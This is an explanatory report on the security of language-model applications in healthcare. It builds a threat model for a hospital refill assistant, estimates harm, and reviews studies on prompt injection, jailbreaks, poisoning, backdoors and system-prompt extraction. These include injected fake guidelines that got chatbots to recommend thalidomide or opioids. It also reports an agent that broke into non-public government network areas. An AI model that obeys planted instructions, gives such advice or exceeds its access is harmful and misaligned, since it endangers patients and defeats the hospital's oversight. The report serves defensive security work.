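# Security of Language-Model Applications in Healthcare and Other Critical Domains, and What Adversarial Testing Before Release Can Show

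## What is a language-model application, and how can it be attacked?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to compute which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. An LLM application is a product that combines such a model with instructions, data sources, tools, filters and people who review its work. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists drafting clinical notes, triage in emergency departments and simulated teaching cases among the uses in medicine. All these products are vulnerable because anyone who can give the model text has some influence over what it does next, and many people in a hospital can do so.

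### A refill request, step by step

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant on its patient portal. The assistant is built from ordinary parts and is similar to the system that *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) models. On a Sunday evening, a patient writes that her blood pressure tablets run out on Thursday and that her ankles have been swelling.

The portal checks her login and passes the message to the orchestrator, conventional software that runs the whole exchange. A filter screens the message for abusive or suspicious content. The orchestrator then performs retrieval, which means fetching documents or records and adding them to the text the model reads before it answers. It fetches her medication list, allergies, last two clinic notes, a letter that a cardiologist at another hospital sent in the spring, and the hospital's rules on repeat prescriptions.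 It also adds the application's memory, a short summary of her earlier conversations. It places the system prompt before all this text. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to be polite, give no diagnosis, pass anything urgent to the duty nurse, and propose refills only for drugs already on the medication list.

The model uses this text to produce a draft reply and a short command to a tool, a function that the application allows the model to call. Here, the tool places a refill proposal in a nurse's queue. An LLM application that can act through tools is called an agent. A second filter checks the output. On Monday morning, a nurse opens the proposal, sees the remark about the ankles, remembers that amlodipine, a commonly prescribed drug, can cause ankle swelling, and phones the patient before approving anything.

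Each part of the application offers an attacker something different.

| Part | What an attacker could reach there |
|---|---|
| Model | Its general behaviour, by tampering with the training data or with the model file before the hospital installs it |
| System prompt | The hospital's rules, which a user may get the model to recite or to disregard |
| Retrieval | The text the model reads, through any document that outsiders can get into the record |
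| Tools | The refill queue, and whatever else the tool's permissions cover |
| Memory | Later conversations, if planted text survives in the summary; other patients' details, if sessions mix |
| Filters | A way past them, by rewording, switching language or using odd characters |
| Human reviewer | The nurse's judgement, through a draft that looks routine |

A system prompt is an unsafe place for secrets, although developers sometimes treat it as safe because users do not see it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that for certain models researchers recovered more than 60% of system prompts with a small fixed set of questions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, therefore advise developers to treat the prompt as configuration that others may recover, and to keep passwords and private data out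 of it.

The application's tools, listed in the tools row, determine how much harm an attack can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot may be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The hospital's tool can only propose. If the hospital let it send prescriptions straight to a pharmacy, the same manipulated sentence could lead to a drug being dispensed. The application would then have more powers than its task needs, which security people call excessive agency.

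### Instructions and data in one stream

Before the model runs, the orchestrator joins the system prompt, the records, the memory and the patient's message into a single sequence, which software splits into tokens (words or fragments of words). The model computes P(next token | all earlier tokens), adds a token, and repeats. Nothing in that calculation requires the model to treat a token from the hospital's developer differently from one in a stranger's letter. Developers insert markers to show where the data begins and train models to give priority to the developer's part. But the markers are more text in the same sequence, and the priority is a tendency learned in training, which often holds but isn't guaranteed to hold for every letter.

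Clinical writing makes the problem worse because it is full of commands. The cardiologist's letter may tell the reader to stop ibuprofen and repeat the potassium test in two weeks. These instructions are meant for a doctor, so the assistant should report them but not act on them. An instruction planted for the assistant to follow differs in who wrote it and why, but the wording alone may not reveal this. A filter that deleted every imperative would also delete much of the clinical content.

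SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old, works in a similar way. For example, a visitor enters a surname in a web form, and a carelessly written program pastes the text into a database command. If the text contains part of a command, the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never interprets the surname as a command. This fix works for every possible input, and a developer can confirm that it is in place by reading the code.

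*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such repair exists for language models. A developer can block a suspicious phrase, but an attacker has endless ways to rephrase it. David C instead describes the model as a confused deputy, meaning a component that someone can trick into using privileges they lack themselves, and he calls LLMs "inherently confusable". NIST does liken the flaw to SQL injection. Both sources attribute it to the mixing of instructions and data, but David C objects that the comparison leads security teams to expect a fix. His argument is based on how present models work, so it doesn't prove that every future design will have the flaw, and he says only that there is a good chance prompt injection will never go away. It is already fairly clear, though, that anyone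 deploying a model now, including the hospital, has to plan for it to follow the wrong text. If they cannot tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong tool.

### The main kinds of attack

Prompt injection, a term that David C dates to 2022, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. It is direct when the user types it. For example, a patient might tell the hospital assistant that its earlier rules have lapsed and that it must now answer in limericks. If the assistant then answers a question about clinic hours in a limerick, the injection has worked. The limerick is harmless, but it shows that a typed message can override the hospital's rules.

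In indirect injection, the attacker's text arrives in something the application reads, such as a document, an image, a web page or an altered message. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. In the hospital, the letter from the other clinic might contain a line in white type asking any software that reads it to end its reply with the name of a football club. The patient who asked about her tablets typed nothing unusual and cannot see why the reply ends that way. NIST stresses that the attacker here is a third party and that the user is often the one harmed.

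Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the early account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person using the application. The paper showed that someone could attack an application without typing anything into it. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on applications they built themselves. In one case, instructions on a web page, invisible to the human reader, affected the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. They also described how an attacker could place instructions on a page for a search engine to retrieve, send an email that an assistant would process, persuade a user to paste in copied text, or hide a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. Text that reached an application's memory could persist into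 later sessions, and an assistant that both reads and sends email could spread an injection to other people, as a computer worm does.

These demonstrations on products from early 2023 showed that the attack route existed but provided little evidence of how often it works. Goh and colleagues note that someone could embed such instructions in imported clinical notes, which a hospital's documentation system would then process routinely.

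A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce output that its safeguards should prevent. For example, if an assistant declines to write sick notes, a patient might ask instead for a scene in a play in which a doctor reads a full sick note aloud. Goh and colleagues list this kind of fictional framing among the techniques for jailbreaking, and it could also draw out unsafe medical advice.

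Experts disagree about whether jailbreaks are a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), from a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, classifies them as one. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a blog note of January 2024, objected when an earlier edition of NIST's report did the same. NIST's 2025 edition puts both jailbreaks and direct injection under a wider heading, direct prompting attacks. The disagreement is partly about words, but the distinction matters in practice. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past refusals that the model's developer trained, whereas in an injection, an attacker tries to override the application's instructions, and the hospital that connected the model to its records and refill queue has to answer for the damage. A model that refuses every request for a sick note might still follow an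 instruction in a letter, because the instruction doesn't look like something to refuse.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants false or malicious material in the data on which developers train or fine-tune the model (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set). For example, a prankster might fill dozens of web pages with the claim that the hospital's car park is free on Sundays. A model trained on those pages may repeat the claim to patients, even though no hospital document contains it. Poisoning can also install a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word or phrase appears in the input. Some writers also use "poisoning" for false documents in a retrieval store, but the remedies differ because the hospital can quickly delete a bad document and cannot readily delete what a model absorbed in training.

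Leakage of records means that the application discloses information to someone with no right to it. In a harmless case, a user asks the assistant to repeat everything in its context, and the answer includes the time of a stranger's flu jab. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that anyone assessing this risk must first say where the data sits, since details can leak from the model's training, retrieval, memory, logs or a tool's output. A measure that blocks one of these routes does not block the others. For example, training a model to memorise less will not help if the orchestrator fetches the wrong patient's file. For chatbots that keep a memory, Goh and colleagues recommend separate storage for each authenticated user.

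### Accident and intent

Security concerns failures that someone intends, while reliability concerns accidental ones. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make a similar distinction, saying that people may exploit a vulnerability or trigger it by accident, but that an attack is always deliberate. A patient who receives the wrong dose in a reply cannot tell whether someone caused the error on purpose, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone estimating how often such errors will happen.

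Let f(x) be the chance that a message x produces a harmful answer, and p(x) the fraction of patients' messages in ordinary use that are x. A reliability engineer wants to know the average chance of harm, which is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all messages. An attacker looks for the message with the largest f(x) among those they can send, and p(x) matters little to them. Suppose, for illustration, that one message in 10,000 produces a harmful answer in ordinary use and the assistant handles 200 messages a day. Patients would then trigger one failure every fifty days on average, but an attacker who finds the wording that causes it can send it repeatedly.

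A good score on an accuracy benchmark therefore shows little about security. A benchmark counts a model's correct answers to a fixed set of questions, and the well-known medical ones, such as MedQA, resemble exams. Goh and colleagues warn that a poisoned model can score as well on them as a clean one. In adversarial testing, people known as a red team attack a system to find its failures, and they change their questions based on how it responds.

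A conventional penetration test is also adversarial, but its testers try to break into computer systems through weak passwords, unpatched servers or badly protected connections. Nagaraja and Bahsi sort threats to a medical LLM system into conventional cyber threats, attacks on the model as a piece of machine learning, and conversational threats that work through input or context. A penetration test mostly covers the conventional group. The hospital's servers could pass one and the white type in the letter would still work, because the letter came in through the proper channel and the orchestrator did what its programmers intended. Conventional attacks still matter, because someone who intercepts a patient's web session can swap one drug name for another in transit without any carefully worded input.

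Counts of known incidents are a poor guide to how much weight to give the conversational group. OWASP (2026) based the new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on thousands of real incidents and on expert opinion, and practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have missed the list on incident numbers alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few successful cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried it yet or if victims had failed to notice, and public data cannot show which of these explanations apply.

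### A threat model for the hospital assistant

A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. It keeps a discussion of security from expanding to everything that could go wrong. NIST's terms for what an attacker can reach include query access (they can send messages), resource control (they can alter documents the model will read), control of training data, and control of the model itself. An attacker's knowledge of how the system works may range from complete to almost none.

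The first potential attacker of the refill assistant is a patient with an ordinary account. She can send messages, read the replies and try again, but she can't see the system prompt or the model's internals. She may want a drug or dose that her record does not support, or another patient's details. The second is an outsider with no account who can get a letter into the record, which gives him resource control. He usually doesn't see the reply, so he can't easily refine his wording, though he could practise on a similar product. He might want to change a stranger's treatment, promote a product or cause disruption. A thief who has taken over a patient's session can read her messages and write in her name. A supplier could tamper with the model before delivery, and an employee could misuse the logs or settings.

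The next step is to identify the attacker's goals and the paths to them. Nagaraja and Bahsi use interference with medical procedures, leakage of health records and disruption of access as the goals. For each path, they ask what must be true beforehand, how the attack proceeds and where it ends. For the outsider's letter to send out the wrong tablets, all of these steps must happen. The hospital must import outside documents without adequate screening, the orchestrator must fetch the letter when the patient asks for her tablets, and the model must follow the planted line. The filter must then let the resulting proposal through, and the nurse must approve it. A leak of records could need fewer steps, because the assistant might disclose something in a reply that no nurse reads first.

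Their method also scores each risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness gets 4 × 5 = 20, corrupted medication advice 4 × 4 = 16, unauthorised procedures 3 × 4 = 12, and one patient's information contaminating another's session 3 × 3 = 9. Two researchers chose these ratings by judgement for a representative system and had not yet checked them with clinicians and security practitioners. They rated the likelihood of prompt injection at 4 because an attacker needs little access or medical knowledge, not because they had measured how often it succeeds. For the invented hospital, where a nurse sees every refill, the score for medication advice might reasonably be lower.

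Nagaraja and Bahsi also draw eight trust boundaries, which are lines between zones with different privileges, and assume that data moving within a zone is safe. That assumption may not hold for the cardiologist's letter. Once a clerk has scanned it, the letter sits in the hospital's own record system beside notes by the hospital's doctors, but a stranger may have written part of it. A threat model for the assistant should therefore include who could have written each piece of text, as well as where it is stored.

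The document should end with its exclusions and its definition of a successful attack. This hospital might exclude burglary of the server room and deliberate harm by a nurse because other rules cover them. It might count an attack as successful once a proposal for a drug or dose that the record does not support reaches the nurse's queue, whether or not she approves it.

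## Why do attacks matter more in critical domains?

A refill proposal that reaches the nurse's queue counts as a successful attack on the hospital assistant, but it harms nobody if she rejects it. How much harm attacks do in a year depends on several things besides how often they succeed, and these multiply:

expected harm = N × a × s × (1 − c) × h

Here N is the number of users, a is the number of attacks per user in a year, and s is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The share of successful attacks that someone catches before they do damage is c, and the average harm of one that nobody catches is h. Attack experiments usually report s, which is not enough on its own to work out the harm.

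A hypothetical comparison of two products shows why. In a music recommender, musicians plant text in their song descriptions to get their songs played more often. In a medication assistant, people try to get a drug or dose that the patient's record does not support. Attackers succeed in 5% of attempts against each product.

| Invented figures for one year | Music recommender | Medication assistant |
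|---|---|---|
| Users (N) | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Attacks per user (a) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Attack success rate (s) | 5% | 5% |
| Share caught in time (c) | 20% | 90% |
| Harm per uncaught success (h) | $0.10 | $20,000 |
| Uncaught successes | 400 | 5 |
| Expected harm | $40 | $100,000 |

The medication assistant has a tenth of the users and much better checking, but its expected harm is still 2,500 times as large. Dollars are a crude measure of an injury, but the guess for h would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to close that gap. Human review also greatly reduces the expected harm. If the hospital removed the nurse and nobody else caught the attacks, all 50 successful attacks would go through and the expected harm would rise to $1 million.

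The equation would be accurate if every factor were measured on the same real attacks. In practice, an analyst might take s from a laboratory test, c from how often nurses catch ordinary mistakes, and h from the average drug error. Their product is probably too low, because attackers choose what they try. Someone who wants opioids will make the request look routine, so the nurse is less likely to catch it than an ordinary mistake. One planted document can affect every patient whose question leads the application to fetch it, so a single successful attack may harm dozens of people.

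### What changes when the stakes are medical

Attacks in critical domains can cause permanent harm. A patient who has swallowed twice her dose may not be able to undo it, and a leaked psychiatric history can't be replaced the way a bank replaces a leaked card number. A music company can release its product, wait for complaints and fix what people exploit, because listeners can skip a bad song. A hospital that did the same would discover its weak points through injured patients, which is much of the reason to look for them before release.

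Medical chatbot users are also poorly equipped to notice a wrong answer, because they are asking about things they don't know. Many have nobody else to ask at the time. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) analysed anonymised messages and found that seven in ten health conversations took place outside clinic hours, defined as 8am to 5pm. AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which about three in ten people said they used AI partly because they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from the survey organisation NORC, found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. So c is probably lowest for the people who most need someone to check the answer. However, AP also reports that about eight in ten US adults had sought health information from a professional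 in the past year, so many of these answers do get a second opinion.

Attackers also have more to gain. ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, writes in *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* that criminals continually try to enter healthcare networks to reach patient data or extract ransoms. An assistant that can read records would give them another way to reach that data, and they could use what it discloses to threaten the hospital or its patients. Other motives depend on what the application does. A person who misuses or resells drugs gains from a false refill, and outsiders have already attacked a live prescription service in Utah. A dishonest clinic gains if software approves its inflated claim, and the seller of a counterfeit device gains if a chatbot recommends it. Outside medicine, a pupil may want a better mark than their work deserves.

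The table uses the same value of a for both products, which understates the medication assistant's risk. Someone with money at stake will also keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a person who tries fifty times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from the ones that fail.

### How many people use them

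For general chatbots, N is already very large. In a Pew Research Center survey of June 2026, described in Yam (2026), *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 34% of US adults said they use chatbots for health, with 25% using them to find the cause of symptoms and 15% to decide whether to see a doctor. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives 32% for the past year. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* reports that this poll reached 1,343 adults in February and March, and that 29% had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health. In the Gallup poll, from late 2025, about a quarter had used an AI tool for health in the previous 30 days. The pollsters asked about different periods, so these numbers don't show a trend, but all of them imply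 tens of millions of people in the US alone.

OpenAI's counts are larger because they cover users worldwide. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), published on 7 January, reported that more than 230 million people a week asked about health and wellness. By 23 July, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the figure at more than 300 million. Both figures are OpenAI's counts of its own users, and outsiders cannot check how it decides which messages are about health.

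The two announcements also describe designs that differ in ways that matter for security. In January, ChatGPT Health was a separate space, open to a small group of early users. It could draw on a user's medical records, and the information in it could not flow back into other chats. More than 70% of early users' health conversations still took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. In the July version, open to US adults, ChatGPT can use connected records in any conversation if the user permits it. It asks each time by default, but users can choose to always allow access. This is more useful for someone with a food allergy who is choosing a restaurant, for example. It also means that a medical record may sit in the same stream of text as material from a web page or another connected app, which the January design made harder. OpenAI says that it runs extra checks before ChatGPT takes an action in another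 app that could disclose health information, and that red teams test those checks.

*Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (Kahn, 2026) reported the product's launch on 11 January. US subscribers can connect their lab results and health records to Claude, but much of the product is for institutions. Anthropic says Claude can read coverage rules, clinical guidelines and patient records, then propose whether an insurer should approve a treatment. It can also sort patient portal messages by urgency. Both tasks involve text from people who want a particular outcome, and an error could delay someone's care even though Claude never speaks to a patient.

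Hospitals are adopting agents too. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for the digital security company Imprivata. Agents were in regular use at 28% of organisations and being piloted or tested at another 44%. Of the leaders who responded, 72% said that staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. Imprivata sells access-control products, so it has an interest in alarming results. Still, a hospital can't estimate any of the factors for an application it doesn't know about.

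### Ordinary error may do more harm

The same arithmetic applies to unintended mistakes. Suppose each of the medication assistant's 100,000 users asks ten questions a year, and one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. That makes 1,000 dangerous answers a year. If nurses catch 90% and each of the other 100 costs $20,000, ordinary errors cost $2 million a year, twenty times as much as the attacks in the table. These numbers are invented too, but the critic's point doesn't depend on their exact values. Ordinary questions far outnumber attacks (a thousand to one in this example), so even a low error rate can cause more injuries than attackers do.

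ECRI's priorities seem to support this. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, its ranking for 2026, puts chatbots first and cybersecurity risks from legacy medical devices eighth. "Misuse" here means relying on a general chatbot for medical decisions it hasn't been validated for, rather than using it maliciously. When ECRI asked one whether an electrosurgical return electrode could go over a patient's shoulder blade, the chatbot wrongly said yes. Following that advice would have put the patient at risk of burns.

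The ranking is weaker evidence than it appears. ECRI chooses the hazards using incident investigations, reporting databases and its own device tests, but it ranks them by its judgement of priority, not by a count of injuries. It also includes cyberattacks under the second hazard, a sudden loss of electronic systems, as one of several causes. Attacks on LLM applications have no entry of their own, so ECRI did not rank them below ordinary error. *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, from the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient-safety agency, adds that ECRI tested only general chatbots, not health products such as ChatGPT Health.

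The best evidence on ordinary use comes from a randomised experiment reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

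When the researchers gave the whole scenario to the models directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition, which the control group had 1.76 times the odds of doing.

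Bean and colleagues read the conversations to find where information was lost. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant's opening message gave only some of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

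People in this study did badly even without an attack. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, a post for the charity Patient Safety Learning, concludes from it that the public needs to be taught how to use these tools. However, the participants were acting, and someone with a real headache may describe it more carefully. The models are also several generations old. OpenAI claims that its newer ones are better at asking for missing context, which would address part of the first loss, but confirming this would take another trial with real users.

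In the experiment, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, so people barely filtered out the wrong suggestions. If they can't recognise an accidental error, they are unlikely to recognise one that an attacker has worded to look plausible. The critic's best evidence for ordinary error is therefore also evidence that c is low for attacks on lay users.

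### Where error and attack overlap

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to false information in a case description. They wrote 300 simulated vignettes, which physicians checked, and put one fabricated detail in each: a laboratory test, a physical or radiological sign, or a medical condition. They ran six models under three conditions and collected 5,400 outputs. They counted an output as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail instead of questioning it or leaving it alone.

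The rate averaged 66% across the six models, and an instruction designed to reduce hallucinations lowered it to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely words instead of sampling among them, gave no significant improvement.

Omar and colleagues call these inputs adversarial attacks, but the label only partly fits. Nobody adjusted the vignettes to defeat a particular model, and a tired doctor who misremembers the name of a test would write much the same text. The rates apply only to records that already contain a fabrication. They don't show how often clinical records contain one, or how often an elaborated detail would change a patient's treatment. The study does show that an attacker may need no special wording, because models elaborated on a false fact in a plausible place more than half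 the time. The same weakness can lead a model to write confidently about a doctor's honest mistake.

*Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) argues that most people who use a model are not attacking it, so worst-case tests show little about how everyday wording changes its answers. The paper proposes research that varies these everyday features and turns the results into guidance for users, like an instruction manual.

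In a pilot study, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on 949 questions from MedQA, an exam-style benchmark, fell from 59.9% to 49.2% when a patient's mistaken belief about the diagnosis was added. Adding a sentence of urgency and anxiety hardly changed average accuracy (58.7%), but the model's answer switched between right and wrong on 13.6% of the questions.

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues took 2,697 questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service and had a model rewrite each one as a neutral clinical description with the same medical content. They then compared the diagnoses that five models proposed for the two versions. The neutral wording produced shorter lists with a larger share of plausible diagnoses, but these lists covered fewer of the most likely conditions and fewer of the dangerous ones that a doctor must not miss. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain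 because the reference answers came from three other language models. When two clinicians checked 50 questions, both found the list of dangerous conditions incomplete for 20% of them.

*Green Shielding* is sometimes a poor fit for the critic's purposes because it proposes to complement red-teaming, not replace it. The result about mistaken beliefs suggests why. A worried patient who writes that it is surely only stress and a fraudster who confidently states a false diagnosis both influence the model's answer in the same way. Making the model less suggestible helps with both.

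### Injuries on record

Records of patients hurt by each cause would settle much of this argument, but the evidence here is limited. ECRI's two summaries and Bettelheim's article describe no confirmed case in which an attack on an LLM application injured a patient.

Bettelheim describes two incidents involving data. In 2024, an Otter meeting agent joined an online meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending in Australia broke into non-public parts of a government network holding information about the country's health programme. Nobody is reported to have manipulated either agent from outside, but experts in the article warn that an outsider might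 take over a physician's agent through injected text.

None of these publications was designed to count such injuries, so the absence of reported cases doesn't show that there have been none. An attack may also look like an ordinary mistake afterwards. If a nurse corrects a wrong dose, the incident report will probably record a wrong dose, and only someone who recovers the text the model read could find the line an attacker planted. Even so, it would be wrong to tell a hospital that this evidence proves attacks on chatbots have injured patients.

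The critic's evidence has a similar gap. Bean and colleagues used invented patients, Omar and colleagues used simulated vignettes, and ECRI's electrode advice, which could have caused burns, was a test answer. By contrast, ECRI says that people have died because staff connected feeding tubes to intravenous lines. The case for ordinary error rests mainly on the very large number of ordinary conversations and on evidence that they tend to go wrong. That is a good reason to expect more injuries from error than from attack at present, but nobody has measured the ratio.

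### How much attention security should get

Suppose the critic is right that the medication assistant's ordinary errors cost $2 million a year and attacks on it cost $100,000. The hospital should probably spend more on reducing errors than on security, but it should judge each additional dollar by how much harm it prevents. If $10,000 of security work would prevent $60,000 of harm, the hospital should do it, however much errors cost in total.

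Harm from attacks can also grow faster than harm from error, because attackers reuse methods that work and tell others about them, while patients don't start asking more dangerous questions because the assistant answered one badly. If a working method spread so that attempts doubled and the success rate rose from 5% to 50%, attack harm would rise twentyfold and equal the $2 million from error. A hospital that sets its security budget by last year's incidents would respond to that increase only after it had happened.

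Some measures help against both honest mistakes and attacks. A nurse who compares every proposal with the record may catch either kind of error, and an assistant that has no ability to send prescriptions won't send a wrong one, whatever the cause. A single kind of test is less likely to reveal both problems. A red team would not have discovered that ordinary people leave out half their symptoms, and a trial with a thousand ordinary patients might never include a letter with instructions hidden in white type that redirect the hospital's assistant.

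How much of the safety budget should go to defending against attacks depends on what the application can access. A user who tricks a symptom chatbot with no access to records, outside documents or tools will mostly mislead himself, so it would be hard to justify spending much of the budget on such defenses.

The hospital's refill assistant is different because it reads letters from strangers, holds other people's records, and proposes drugs that some people would lie to get. It needs a separate budget for security, even if preventing errors still takes the larger share.

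## Can an attacker make a medical chatbot give dangerous advice?

Researchers acting as attackers have often made medical chatbots give dangerous advice, and in one study they almost always succeeded, though mostly against models that are now old. Their success rates are estimates of s in the harm calculation. The rates apply only once the attacker's text has reached the model, and they don't account for the chance that a nurse or patient would catch the bad answer. These attacks happen while the model is in use, unlike fine-tuning attacks, which corrupt a model before anyone uses it.

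### Hidden text in a patient's message

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) scripted conversations between a patient and a chatbot for 12 clinical scenarios. In five, the attacker wanted the model to recommend red ginseng, for example to someone with diabetes or blood in their stool. In four, the goal was oxycodone, a strong opioid, for complaints such as a cough or a tension headache. The other three involved meperidine for a patient taking an antidepressant that interacts dangerously with it, methotrexate with ginseng in pregnancy, and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

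Each conversation had six turns. The patient described a complaint and then, at turn 3, asked for a treatment. The model made its main recommendation at turn 4, the patient asked about safety at turn 5, and the model gave follow-up advice at turn 6. The researchers' software added the attack to the patient's turn 3 message just before sending it to the model. For most of the less dangerous goals, the added text used the patient's details to make the recommendation seem reasonable. For the most dangerous ones, it supplied invented guidelines and meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies). An attack succeeded if the model made an unsafe recommendation at turn 4.

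Lee and colleagues tested three small, cheap models, which they describe as common in health settings with few resources. They ran every scenario on each model three times with the attack and three times without it, producing 108 conversations of each kind.

| Model | Unsafe advice at turn 4 | Unsafe advice at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
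| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All attacked conversations | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Only 4 of the 108 ordinary conversations led to an unsafe recommendation at turn 4, so the attack caused most of the failures. The failures at turn 6 came after the patient had asked about safety, so asking often didn't undo the attack. The evidence of lasting influence is weaker for opioids. At turn 6, 18 of 36 attacked conversations still contained unsafe opioid advice, but so did 10 of 36 ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues call the advice in those 10 mildly inappropriate.

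The 94.4% success rate gives every attack equal weight, whether the goal was to make the chatbot recommend ginseng for high blood pressure or thalidomide in pregnancy. All 27 attacks in the moderate-harm scenarios succeeded, but leaving them out only lowers the rate to 92.6% (75 of 81), so they don't account for the high result. The 108 attacks were less varied than their number suggests, because they covered only 12 scenarios, each run nine times.

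The 91.7% success rate that the abstract gives for extremely high-harm scenarios is probably wrong, because the paper's results by harm level don't match its scenario table. The table lists five extremely high-harm scenarios and four high-harm ones, which at nine runs each should give 45 and 36 conversations. The results instead give 33 successes out of 36 for extremely high harm and 42 out of 45 for high harm. All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku. Three involved thalidomide, which is rated extremely high harm in the table, and three involved oxycodone for a cough or flu, which is rated high harm. If the table is right, the correct figures are 42 of 45 (93.3%) for extremely high harm and 33 of 36 (91.7%) for high harm. Lee and colleagues may have swapped the labels or moved a scenario from one level to the other. The total is still 102 successes out of 108.

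In October 2025, the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on the flagship models of the time, but moved the attack to before the patient's first message. They ran it five times on each model. It succeeded in all five runs on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the models recommended thalidomide in five runs without the attack.

Five runs leave a lot of room for chance. If an attack's true success rate is p, the probability that it succeeds in five independent runs out of five is p⁵. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the value of p at which this probability is 2.5%:

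p = 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.48

The true rate for GPT-5 and for Gemini could therefore be from about 48% to 100%. For Claude, with 4 out of 5, it could be from about 28% to 99%. These results can't show that Claude resisted better than the other two, but they make it unlikely that this attack works only rarely on any of them.

Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide all three times in the main experiment, while attacks on the newer and larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded four times out of five. The two models faced different attacks, so these results don't show that the newer one is weaker. In the one attack that failed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to use the injected material and then corrected itself.

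### What the attacker must already control

Lee and colleagues imagine malicious code in the patient's browser, perhaps in a compromised extension, that alters her message before it leaves her computer. This is an indirect injection because she didn't write the attack and can't see it, although it reaches the model as if she had typed it.

Code in a compromised browser that can rewrite a patient's question may well be able to rewrite the answer too. It could replace the model's safe advice with something else on her screen, and safety training would not prevent this. Lee and colleagues list modified responses from the model's interface as one possible route of attack. The patient would therefore be almost as exposed with a model that resisted all 108 attacks as with one that resisted none.

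Altering the question can be less work for an attacker than replacing the answers. A single block of text can be enough, because the model then adapts the bad advice to the patient and answers her follow-up questions. Someone who replaces the answers has to write convincing ones or connect another model to do so. If the attacker alters the question, though, the chatbot's provider can see the dangerous answer and might block it. If the code changes the answer inside the browser, the provider sees only the safe version, so a capable attacker might well prefer this method.

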